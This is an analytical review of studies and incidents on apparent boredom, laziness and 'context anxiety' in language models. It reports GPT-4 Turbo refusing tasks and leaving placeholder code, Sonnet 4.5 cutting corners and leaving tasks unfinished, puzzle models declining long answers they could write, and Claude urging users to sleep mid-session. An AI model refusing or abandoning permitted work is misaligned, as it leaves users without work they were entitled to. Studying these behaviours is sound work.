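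| Earlier exchanges | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |
| Summarising news | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Judging film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
| Questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |

All four models did best after more algebra, the opposite of what we would expect if variety restored effort. The uncertainties are large, though, at more than ten percentage points in several cases, and most histories made little difference when the last question was about a film review.

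Six exchanges would hardly bore a person, and the models tested are old. The test also reveals little about boredom from doing the work, because Gupta and colleagues supplied the earlier answers themselves. A better test would give a current model either two hundred invoices or two hundred different small tasks of the same total length, and compare its accuracy on the same next invoice after each. Without such a comparison, the evidence that monotony itself makes models perform worse is very weak.

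### A hundred greetings

The best evidence for boredom comes from conversations in which the model has no work to do. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview (the report a company publishes about a new model), Anthropic studied what happens when a user sends only "hi", over and over. For about seven turns, the model expressed confusion and remarked on the pattern. It then turned the greetings into a project, such as a story or a newsletter, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. In one conversation, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain called Lord Bye-ron. In many replies, the model tried to get the user to write something else and stressed that it would gladly answer any other message. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or just "hi".

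Earlier models had reacted differently in informal one-off tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote that it would stop responding and then sent "[No response]", while Claude Opus 3 treated the exchange as a kind of meditation.

A bored person might make up stories and ask for a change of subject, so these replies are good evidence that a model can write as a bored person would. Simple copying doesn't predict the stories, because a model that only copied would return the same greeting every time. Copying better explains what happened afterwards, because once a reply contains a cast of animals and a numbered chapter, the next reply has a format to continue, and a reply of one emoji is easy to repeat. A search for novelty would explain the stories but not the replies at the hundredth turn, unless the bored person has given up by then.

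Anthropic doesn't describe giving the model a real task after the greetings, so we can't tell from these conversations whether it would have performed worse on one. One could test this by comparing how well the model writes a difficult proof after a hundred identical greetings and after equally long but varied small talk.

### Agents whose work keeps coming back

A more widely reported experiment, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026), does involve work. It ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompt told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to a set of rules. In half the sessions, a simulated manager soon accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times, saying only that it still didn't fully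 meet the rules. The experiment also varied pay, the manager's politeness and whether workers who performed poorly risked being shut down. Afterwards, each model answered political survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

After the repeated revisions, all three models expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Only Claude also expressed more support for redistribution and trade unions. Pay and politeness made no big difference.

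The shifts were small, about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Claude's shift was still 0.6 standard deviations because its answers varied little between sessions. Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* mentions overworked agents adopting the attitudes of disgruntled workers, which makes the change sound more dramatic than it was.

It is unclear whether repetition caused the change. The models in the "grinding" sessions also received several unexplained rejections and had longer conversations in their context. A worker whose boss keeps rejecting good work without explanation has reason to be resentful, even if the work is interesting. To separate the effects of repetition and rejection, the manager could accept each summary and then ask for another just like it.

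Imas and colleagues describe the models as role-playing, in a sense. The training text contains many complaints about pointless work under an unfair boss, and the prompt casts the model as a worker. Some of the models' writing also indicated that they had recognized the setup as an experiment. The political survey measured what the models wrote about society, not whether their summaries got worse, so it isn't evidence that monotony lowers performance.

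A smaller follow-up experiment tested whether the attitudes could last beyond a session. Models wrote a note to a future copy of themselves, and new sessions began with that note and easy work. The notes rarely mentioned politics but usually described the working conditions. On average, copies that received a note from a "grinding" session expressed more radical views. These copies had never done the repetitive work, so the text of the note was enough to produce the effect.

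### Models left to talk to each other

In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic reported on 30-turn conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that had no task and were given instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of the conversations, the models soon began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely and, in most cases, moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit words, emoji and empty messages that stood for silence. Anthropic had not trained for this and called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from different starting points. If boredom leads to a search for novelty, the models should have kept changing the subject instead.

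The change from philosophy to spirituality is new material of a sort, but the conversations narrowed as they went on. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. This looks much more like settling into a pattern than seeking novelty. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ko and Geiping, mentions the writer Scott Alexander's possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tone. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about sixteen times as effusive as the first.

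When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the thanks and before the spiritual messages. The conversations had reached a natural end by then, so stopping isn't evidence of boredom. The later turns exist only because the software kept requesting replies after both sides had finished.

The end state also depends on the model. In the later system card, Anthropic reports spiritual bliss in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended in exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop. Some conversations began with a small project the copies had invented, such as a poem, but the structure faded within a few turns.

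Ko and Geiping tested whether such end states are specific to each model. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first with copies of themselves and then with one another. They converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. Conversations between copies started close together and then moved towards different regions for different models. Repeated runs of selected models ended in similar regions, and the general pattern was the same when the models had neutral roles instead of debating.

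Their numerical score for how separate the regions are is less convincing. It is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as separation. But that average distance is the sum of the two models' spreads and the squared distance between their centres, so the score can't be below 1. Two models with identical final replies would score 2, and half of the published scores are below 2. The plots and repeated runs are better evidence, as are the differences in style that another model rated. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did, and Grok 4.1 agreed with its partner least.

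A different partner also provides variety, which should help a bored model. Ko and Geiping found that models took on some of their partner's habits. On average, GPT-4.1 nano's final replies moved about two thirds of the way from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's, and Claude Haiku's moved about a quarter of the way. Partners of Claude Haiku began to comment on the conversation more, and partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering. The replies also moved in directions unrelated to the partner's usual style. Some of that extra movement could be a response to novelty, but it could equally be ordinary variation between runs.

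## The "lazy" GPT-4 of 2023 and the Claude that sent users to bed

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. Some guessed that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December, an idea known as the winter break hypothesis. Boredom would have to be caused by the conversation, whereas this hypothesis concerns a change between dates. But the main evidence for the hypothesis is a simple experiment with published figures, so anyone can check how well the experiment supports it.

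Users said answers had become shorter and that GPT-4 refused tasks or explained how to do them instead of doing them. In code, it left comments like "add logic here" where the code should have been. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in November that GPT-4 could still do the tasks but tended to hand them back to the user, as CIO Dive reported. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints on X, writing that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix.

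Someone asked in reply how a model could change if nobody had changed it. The weights were fixed, but ChatGPT's system prompt includes the current date, which changes every day. So the date could have affected the model's responses, as the winter break hypothesis proposed.

### 954 answers to one prompt

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested it on GPT-4 Turbo, then the newest version of GPT-4. He wrote two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December, and followed each with the same request to program a machine-learning task without libraries. He collected 477 answers per date. According to Lynch's post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. A t-test gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that if the date had no effect on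 average length, a gap this large would occur less than once in four million such experiments.

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which for two groups of *n* answers is the standard deviation times √(2/*n*). Lynch's post doesn't give the standard deviation, but we can calculate it from his p-value, which for 954 answers corresponds to a ratio of about 5.21. The standard error is therefore 212/5.21, or about 40.7 characters, and the standard deviation is 40.7/√(2/477), or about 628. This makes the 212-character difference about a third of a standard deviation. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen May answer would be longer than a randomly chosen December answer about 59% of the time.

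Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test was invalid because the lengths were not normally distributed. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (Van der Watt, 2023) reports that he then ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a t-test needs the averages to be close to normally distributed, not the individual lengths, and averages of 477 answers usually are unless a few answers are extremely long. The failed replication looks more serious, but its details are hard to confirm. Van der Watt doesn't give a sample size. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a second-hand summary, describes an unnamed user who collected 80 answers per month with ChainForge, a tool for comparing prompts, and got a p-value of about 0.089. The user was probably Arawjo, who developed ChainForge,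 but according to the summary the p-value came from a t-test, the method he had objected to.

If 80 is right, the replication was too small. The standard error would be 628 × √(2/80), or about 99 characters, so a true difference of 212 characters would be only 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual significance threshold of about 2. Since the measured difference varies by about one standard error from one experiment to the next, Arawjo would have had only about a 56% chance of finding a significant difference even if Lynch was exactly right. For a 90% chance, he would have needed about 190 answers per month.

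With 80 answers per month, the replication's p-value of 0.089 corresponds to a difference of about 170 characters, four fifths of the difference Lynch found. The summary doesn't specify which month had the shorter answers. If it was December, the replication slightly supports Lynch.

### A date or a December effect?

Matei Zaharia, chief technology officer of the software company Databricks, told CIO Dive that training text written in December might be less detailed than text written in May. He also said the effect was small enough that it could be chance. Lynch's p-value makes chance in the sampling of answers very unlikely, but it doesn't account for luck in the choice of prompt, because Lynch tested only one. Another coding task might have produced longer answers in December, and other pairs of months might have differed as much as May and December.

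A larger test of dates gives some idea of how likely this is. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters exam questions, school maths problems, programming tasks and requests with strict formatting rules, changing only the date in the system prompt. The software always chose the most probable token, and repeated runs with the same date and setup gave identical answers, so any difference came from the date.

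Switching between two dates in 2024 to 2026 changed the text of the final answer in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Answer length changed by an average of 5% to 27%, up or down. Even a change of a day or two could matter. When the date was 10 February 2025, Llama-3.2-3B got an algebra question wrong because it failed to reduce 2 to 0 in arithmetic modulo 2. When the date was 12 February, it got the question right. The season is not a plausible explanation for a difference between dates so close together. Overall accuracy typically differed by only 2.3 percentage points between two dates, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

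For the two Llama models, the month mattered more than the day or the year. Dates in January changed the output of Llama-3.2-3B five times as much as its median date did, and dates in December about twice as much. Zahran and colleagues can't attribute this to winter, because they measured change from a baseline in July and Llama's system prompt states that its knowledge ends in December 2023. The effect could come from distance from July or closeness to that date. For Mistral and gpt-oss, the year mattered most. A habit learned from people's December writing should appear in more of these models, since all of them trained on large amounts of human text.

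Zahran and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 Turbo or measure whether December answers were shorter, so Lynch's result still holds for his prompt. But changing the date commonly changes the length of answers. To show that December itself shortens them, a tester would need to try many prompts with several dates in every month, and ideally other times when people slow down, such as weekends.

### From 5% shorter to refusing

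If the December effect is real, it might explain the refusals. The average drop was 212 characters, which is a few lines of code in an answer of about 4,300 characters, but a few very short answers could produce a drop that small. If one December answer in nineteen were a refusal of 300 characters and the rest were as long as in May, the average would fall by the same 5%.

Lynch's figures make this very unlikely. A mixture of long answers and a few very short ones has a wide spread. If 5.3% of the December answers were 300-character refusals, the standard deviation across the two months would be about 634 characters even with all the other answers equal in length. That is already above the 628 implied by the p-value, and real answers to a coding task vary in length. So most of the difference probably came from somewhat shorter answers, which isn't what users were complaining about.

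Zahran and colleagues also searched for the most disruptive dates in any year. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the exam questions fell by 36.5 percentage points when the date was set to 17 January 3846, mostly because it refused to answer. Its responses sometimes mentioned that its knowledge ended in 2023. Setting the date to 14 July 3846 did no harm, so an implausible year is not enough by itself to cause the drop. No date they tried between 2024 and 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model.

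### Laziness by version

If GPT-4 was lazy because of the season, its laziness should have eased in the new year and returned the following December. If the problem was a particular version, complaints should have started soon after its release and lasted until a better one replaced it. According to the Ximalaya summary, they began after OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo at its developer event on 6 November, which is early for a seasonal slowdown.

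Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* measures laziness more directly than Lynch did. Aider is a program that lets models edit code, and each of its 89 test tasks required a model to move a piece of code out of a large block without omitting any of it. GPT-4 Turbo replaced code with "lazy" comments in 12 tasks and passed 20% of the tests. When it had to write its changes as a unified diff, a standard format that other programs read, it used such comments in only 4 tasks and passed 61%.

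If GPT-4 lacked motivation, as lazy people do, a reward or an appeal to sympathy should help. Aider's developer tried telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. Scores fell with both the old format and the new diff format. Prompts about being tireless and diligent also helped much less than switching to diffs. The article suggests that a diff looks like data for a program, whereas the old format was more like a message to a person, who would understand a note such as "include the original method here". This explanation relies on patterns in training text and correctly predicts that the format matters. CIO Dive mentions a user who got longer answers by promising a tip, but longer answers aren't necessarily complete.

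The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 59% of the tasks using diffs, although 28% of the files were too big for its context window. It therefore passed about 82% of the tasks it could attempt, while GPT-4 Turbo passed 61% of all tasks. The comparison favors the older model because the files that fit were smaller, but it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo was worse at this kind of work for reasons unrelated to the month.

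On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". It gave no cause. A post on the forum of the code editor Cursor soon pointed out that the new model had done worse on Aider's benchmark than the one it was meant to improve. According to Best of AI's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding*, the model OpenAI released in April, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, passed only 34% and was the laziest of all the GPT-4 Turbo models, so by this measure laziness got worse as winter ended.

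OpenAI's remarks also suggest that differences between model versions were the cause. In December, the company wrote that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process" and that separate training runs, even on the same data, can produce models with noticeably different personalities and refusal behaviour. It added that a problem may affect only some prompts, which makes it hard to find. This could explain why users took a few weeks to agree that something was wrong. It remains unknown what in GPT-4 Turbo's training made it leave work unfinished.

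### "Get some rest"

In spring 2026, users reported that Claude kept telling them to go to bed during sessions. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found that hundreds of people had described this on Reddit. Claude simply told some of them to "get some rest", but told one, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Another user wrote that Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning and said they would continue "in the morning". A user quoted in Glitchwire's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep* had barely started when Claude suggested that they had "done enough for today".

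Some users found this thoughtful and others found it irritating, but both groups treated it as something a caring or bossy person would do. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called it "a bit of a character tic" in a post on X. He wrote that the company was aware of it and hoped to fix it in future models, but he did not give a cause.

"Tic" is also a word for human behavior, but it implies less than "caring" does. Someone who cares about your sleep checks the time and stops when you say you have just got up, whereas a tic recurs whether or not it suits the occasion. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, describes an earlier example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In July 2025, it asked whether to delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav argues that training produces such phrases and that only a new model gets rid of them.

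Users and outside experts proposed several more specific explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | Time of day | Session length | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for users' wellbeing | More advice when the text suggests it is late or the user is tired | More in long or intense sessions | Starts or changes with a newly trained version |
| Saving computing power | More at times of high demand | More in long sessions, which cost more per message | Could start or stop overnight without a new model |
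| Nearly full context | No effect | Only near the limit | Later in versions with larger windows |
| Imitation of human chat | Follows cues in the text, whatever the actual time | More when the conversation looks as though it is ending | Some in every version, but more or less depending on post-training |

Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research company, suggested that a model might start using phrases like "good night" when its context is nearly full. That doesn't fit a user who was just getting started. Even the smaller context window of older Claude models holds about 150,000 words, more than most chats reach. A model might still wrap up early because it wrongly treats its context as nearly full, which developers call "context anxiety", but none of the users mentioned a limit in their reports.

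The theory that Claude sent users to bed to save computing power has the least support. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers it unlikely because Claude can't see how much someone uses it, and because Anthropic had just arranged for much more computing capacity. The first reason isn't decisive, since a company could put an instruction to end long chats in every system prompt. But Anthropic notes in *Protecting well being of users* that its system prompts are public, so users could find such an instruction. Lower usage limits would also save more computing power than a polite suggestion that the user ignores. During an unrelated decline in quality in September 2025, Anthropic stated that it never intentionally degrades its models because of demand (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is only the company's own claim, and it concerns quality rather than bedtime, but there is no evidence against it.

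Derikiants also suggested that a hidden system prompt might be responsible. McAllister's answer counts against this, because Anthropic can change a system prompt at any time and would not need to wait for future models. His answer fits much better with a habit stored in the model's weights.

Such a habit could come from training for wellbeing. Anthropic writes that it rewards its models for appropriate replies in sensitive conversations, with the rewards based partly on its idea of Claude's ideal character. A model that has learned to show concern when someone is in distress might also show it to someone who has been debugging for hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez rejects a deliberate wellbeing feature as the explanation, again because Claude can't see a person's usage. But a trained habit doesn't need that information, because a few words in the conversation, such as "one last thing", could trigger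 it.

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thinks the model is repeating what people write in similar situations, since its training data includes many books in which humans need sleep. Long human chats about work often end with someone saying that it's late. Both this explanation and the previous one could be true, since the wording could come from human chats and post-training could have made it more frequent.

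The reports of Claude sending people to bed at 8:30 in the morning may not favour imitation over a response to the hour, because a model can respond only to the hour indicated by the text. Suppose someone mentions at midnight that they are tired, goes to bed, and opens the same chat at breakfast. Without a timestamp, nothing in the context shows that the night has passed, so "good night" would be a sensible reply whichever kind of training produced it. The same advice would be much stranger in a new chat at 8:30, but it is unclear from the reports which users had started one.

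The repetition may partly come from in-context learning, with each reminder making another more likely. If so, deleting the first reminder should prevent many of the later ones. A model trained to care about tired users should instead produce the reminder again as long as the signs of tiredness remain.

There is little evidence about which versions of Claude did this. Glitchwire quotes a user who wrote on 11 May that it was "never a thing before 4.6", meaning the 4.6 generation of Claude models. An article reposted on longform.social traces the behaviour back to at least March. Both fit a change in post-training, but people also notice a habit more once others have pointed it out. Hundreds of complaints among a very large number of users don't show how often Claude gave this advice, or whether it did so more often than before.

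We therefore don't know which part of the training was responsible, why the advice came so early in some sessions, or whether the time of day made any difference. Anthropic could easily run an experiment, and anyone with access to the models could do so fairly easily. A tester could take a few hundred saved conversations that never mention sleep, timestamp one copy of each 9 a.m. and another 2 a.m., and cut some of them short. Running each copy many times on models from before and after the 4.6 generation would show how often each model tells the user to go to bed under each condition.

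## "Context anxiety": models that stop before they run out of room

In September 2025, the software company Cognition described a model that hurried to finish because of a limit on its context. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that plans and writes software by itself, and had just rebuilt it around Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, Marcu (2025) reported an 18% gain in planning performance and behaviour so different that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. In a longer post, the company called one of these behaviours "context anxiety".

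*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) summarises that post. As Sonnet 4.5 approached what it took to be the end of its context window, it started summarising its work and making quicker decisions. Sometimes it cut corners or left a task unfinished with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition fixed this by switching on a mode with a million-token window but never letting Devin use more than 200,000 tokens. After that, the model behaved normally.

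### Where the model got its number

A model has to rely on the text to track how full its context is, because it can't detect this directly. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, an October 2025 guide for developers, Anthropic's software inserts a line at the start of a conversation giving the total budget, which was normally 200,000 tokens. After each tool call it inserts an update, for example that the model has used 35,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to keep working until the end by using these numbers, and compared a model without them to a contestant on a cooking show without a clock.

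The million-token mode also raised the announced total to a million. Suppose Devin has used 150,000 tokens. In the normal mode, the inserted line shows 50,000 remaining, a quarter of the budget. In the larger mode, it shows 850,000, or 85%. Even at Cognition's cap of 200,000, the line would show four fifths of the budget remaining.

Cognition had in effect run the test for anxiety proposed at the start, and the model's behaviour depended on the announced limit rather than the real one. This is evidence against length itself causing the behaviour, but not against a trained habit of wrapping up when little room appears to be left. Nolan gives no figures for how often the model hurried before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

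Oddly, Sonnet 4.5 underestimated its remaining space even though Anthropic's software was supplying the exact count. Perhaps it estimated the count between updates, which come only after tool calls, or confused the space it had with its estimate of the space it would need.

Anthropic also acknowledged in its prompting advice that Claude may "naturally try to wrap up work" near the limit. It suggested telling the model that the software would compact its context automatically, so it could continue indefinitely, and that it should never stop a task early. This prompt combines information about the limit with a direct order, so if it works, we can't tell which of the two changed the model's behavior.

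Anthropic found that with compaction alone, Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up too early on long coding jobs. A full reset worked, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and reads a handoff note from the previous one. Both methods shorten the text, so length is again a poor explanation. The compaction summary may have preserved signs that the job was nearly over, although a good handoff note could do that too.

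Opus 4.5 largely stopped behaving this way, and Anthropic later described the resets as "dead weight". The newer model may have been calmer, or it may have had no countdown to react to. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's guide lists four models that receive the countdown (Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5), and Opus 4.5 is not among them. Giving Opus 4.5 the same running count as Sonnet 4.5 would show which explanation is right.

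Opus models from 4.7 onward don't receive the countdown by default, but developers can supply one. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that shows the model how many tokens remain for a job, so that it can pace itself and "finish gracefully". If a developer allows 64,000 tokens for a code review, for example, the model reasons less as the number falls. Cognition complained about similar behavior, but here the developer has chosen the limit and wants the model to respect it.

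Some models stop early even without a countdown. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" among the issues to watch for with Haiku 5.5, which doesn't receive a countdown by default. The list doesn't give a cause.

### Listing 4,095 moves

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, set out to measure context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player moves one disk at a time, can use a third peg, and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, because the player has to move the smaller disks off the largest, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. A stack of *n* disks therefore takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and twelve take 4,095.

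The method is the same for any number of disks, but the answer gets very long with more disks. The prompt required every move on its own line, with no other text in the final answer. Igbinedion and colleagues gave six models 30 problems at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks. Of the 1,620 runs, 1,585 were usable.

To detect anxiety, language models acting as judges read each tested model's reasoning and counted statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out, such as "I cannot print all the moves". The judges had to ignore remarks that only called the puzzle difficult. A failed run counted as "anxiety-driven" if the model gave up and blamed a lack of room, and as "capability-driven" if it tried and got the answer wrong. Under these instructions, a calm remark that nobody wants to read four thousand lines could count as anxiety, because the judges also counted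 statements that the answer was merely impractical to write out.

The shares varied widely. The table also compares each model's output limit with the length of the 12-disk answer, using the paper's estimates of 25 tokens per move for Claude models and 13 for the others.

| Model | Output limit (tokens) | Length of the 12-disk answer (tokens) | Failures classed as anxiety-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
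| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64,000 | 102,000 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60,000 | 53,000 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | 53,000 | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 128,000 | 53,000 | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 102,000 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | 53,000 | 5.1% |

Igbinedion and colleagues write that every problem fitted within the models' limits, but the longest answer, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks, was too long for the two Claude models. A Claude model that declined to write it out for lack of room was right. Going by the accuracies in the paper, about 35% of Sonnet 3.7's failures were on 12 disks, and it refused nearly all of these. So nearly half of its "anxiety-driven" failures may have been correct judgements. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 had room for the answer, but with fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning.

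Lack of room doesn't explain the differences between models, though. Sonnet 4.5 had the same limit as Sonnet 3.7 and the same answer to write, yet its responses rarely contained complaints, even though its behaviour had led Cognition to coin the term. The announced budget of 200,000 tokens may have made complaints less likely. More likely, hurrying at the end of a long job and refusing to write a long list are different behaviours.

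The judge models were not very reliable either. Three people labelled 50 of the reasoning texts using the same instructions. They agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the panel of judge models agreed with them at 0.42. The judge models flagged 21% of the texts that the people had labelled free of anxiety. At that rate, they would have flagged about a fifth of Gemini's failures even if all of those texts were free of anxiety, but they flagged 5.1%. The error rate must therefore differ between models or kinds of text, which makes the smaller differences in the table hard to interpret.

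### Did the models overestimate the work?

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that anxiety comes from a mistaken estimate. On their account, a model expects the solution to need more tokens than it really does, concludes that it won't fit, and gives up. Their evidence is the ratio

*T* = estimated tokens / actual tokens used,

with the most extreme 1% of values at each end pulled in. The average was about 1.24 in runs with anxiety and 0.81 in runs without it, which means that the models overestimated by 24% in the former and underestimated by 19% in the latter.

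But they asked for the estimate after the model had finished, by showing it its own solution and asking it to count the tokens. This measures how well a model can judge the length of a text in front of it. A model that gave up on a puzzle must have done so before it was asked, and nobody recorded what it expected then.

Dividing by the actual length creates another problem. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 13,300 tokens for a non-Claude model. Suppose one model writes the whole list and estimates 10,800 tokens, for a ratio of 0.81. Another stops after 100 moves and 1,300 tokens and estimates 1,612, for a ratio of 1.24. The model that stopped early was wrong by only 312 tokens, while the one that finished was wrong by about 2,500. If models tend to overestimate short lengths and underestimate long ones, as people often do with quantities they can't count, then stopping early would produce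 the overestimate.

A model might also misread the question and estimate the length of the complete solution. If it had written 1,300 tokens of a 13,300-token answer, even a perfect estimate of that length would give a ratio above 10.

A fairer test would be to ask the model for its estimate before it starts, then compare that estimate with the known length of the full answer. If Igbinedion and colleagues are right, runs in which the model gives up should begin with higher estimates than its other runs on the same puzzle.

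### Worse answers and longer ones

Runs with anxiety were also less accurate. To allow for the fact that harder puzzles cause both complaints and errors, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted the equation

accuracy = constant + β × anxiety + model effect + disk effect,

where "anxiety" is the judges' rating. They found β = −0.153, so accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower with anxiety than without it.

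Some of this gap follows from the scoring. A run counts as correct only if it contains the full list of moves, so a run in which the model writes that it won't give the list, and then doesn't, is wrong by definition. The adjustment is also rough, because it assumes that an extra disk lowers every model's accuracy equally. Every model got everything right with 2 disks, but reported accuracies with 8 disks ranged from 22% to 61%.

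Giving up lowers a model's accuracy only if the model would otherwise have succeeded. On 12 disks it probably wouldn't have, since no model scored above 4%. (The accuracies need some caution, because figures such as 2% and 99% are impossible with 30 problems per size.) Even a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake has only a 1.7% chance of making all 4,095 moves correctly. Giving up matters much more on 7 or 8 disks, where the same model might well have succeeded.

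Among correct answers, those a judge rated as anxious were 54% longer. Igbinedion and colleagues interpret the extra length as inefficiency caused by worry. But a correct list for a given puzzle has a nearly fixed length, so most of the extra text must be reasoning. A model that debates whether to write out the list will reason for longer. Longer reasoning also contains more sentences in which a judge might find a complaint, so the length could be causing the anxiety rating.

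Igbinedion and colleagues checked whether their results held on a second task, in which models had to find the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. Accuracy was again markedly lower in runs with anxiety. But correct answers were shorter with anxiety than without it, so the claim that anxiety makes successful answers longer did not hold on this task.

The grid task could be better evidence of misjudgement than the tower task. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that the largest grid needs about 6,900 tokens, assuming the model writes out the whole grid after every move. But the prompt asked only for lines such as "Move UP", and the longest path had 24 of them, so a model that considered the answer too long to write would clearly be wrong.

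Some models do decline to write long answers, more often as the answers get longer, and as a result they sometimes fail a puzzle they could have solved. The overestimates don't establish why they decline. Companies train assistants to be concise, and users rarely want a reply of a thousand nearly identical lines. A model with a habit of brevity would write "this is too long to list" without having estimated anything. Changing the announced limit would help separate the two explanations, but the puzzle prompt didn't mention a limit.

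### Training the complaint away

Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to remove the behaviour. They collected solutions from several models, kept those that were correct and contained no complaint about length, and trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on the reasoning but not on the final lists of moves. In one version, they trained it only on puzzles with an even number of disks and tested it on puzzles with an odd number.

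The rate of detected anxiety fell from 5% to 2% with 3 disks, from 28% to 12% with 5, and from 63% to 34% with 7. The paper reports an overall reduction of more than half. Accuracy rose by less. Out of 30 problems at each size, the number the model solved stayed at 29 with 3 disks, rose from 23 to 25 with 5, and rose from 1 to 2 with 7.

A more informative comparison is with a copy that Igbinedion and colleagues trained on all the correct solutions, including those with complaints. That copy solved only 14 of the 5-disk puzzles, so removing the complaints from the training data made a real difference to accuracy. The filter seems to have mattered less on the smallest grids, which neither copy had trained on. The original model solved one of 30, the copy trained without complaints solved 9, and the copy trained with them solved 7.

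A few passes over selected examples changed the behaviour substantially, so many of the refusals probably did not come from a fixed inability. The change fits a habit at least as well as a mistaken estimate, since the training examples taught the model to reason without a certain kind of remark. To support the estimate account, the researchers would need to show that the model's token estimates improved along with its behaviour, but they report only accuracy, length and detected anxiety. The retrained model also sometimes persisted for up to 38,000 tokens and still gave a wrong answer.

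### Clearing space that isn't needed yet

In November 2026, an NVIDIA report, *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), applied the term to something else. Agents in the study decided when to compact and which stretch of their history to summarise, and the harness archived the original in case they needed it again. The main test was 90 questions about US government finances, which required searching a large set of documents. The researchers varied the context size from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

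They normally told the agents to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. When they removed that instruction, some models compacted much earlier. Kimi K3's median first compaction fell from about 84% to 29% of a 128,000-token budget, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 83% to 40% of a 256,000-token budget. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it first compacted at a median of 16% of the 128,000-token budget, or about 20,000 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

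Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety and cite Igbinedion's work on models that misjudge their remaining tokens. But their own agents had a live indicator of how full the context was, so an agent that compacts at 16% probably doesn't believe its context is nearly full.

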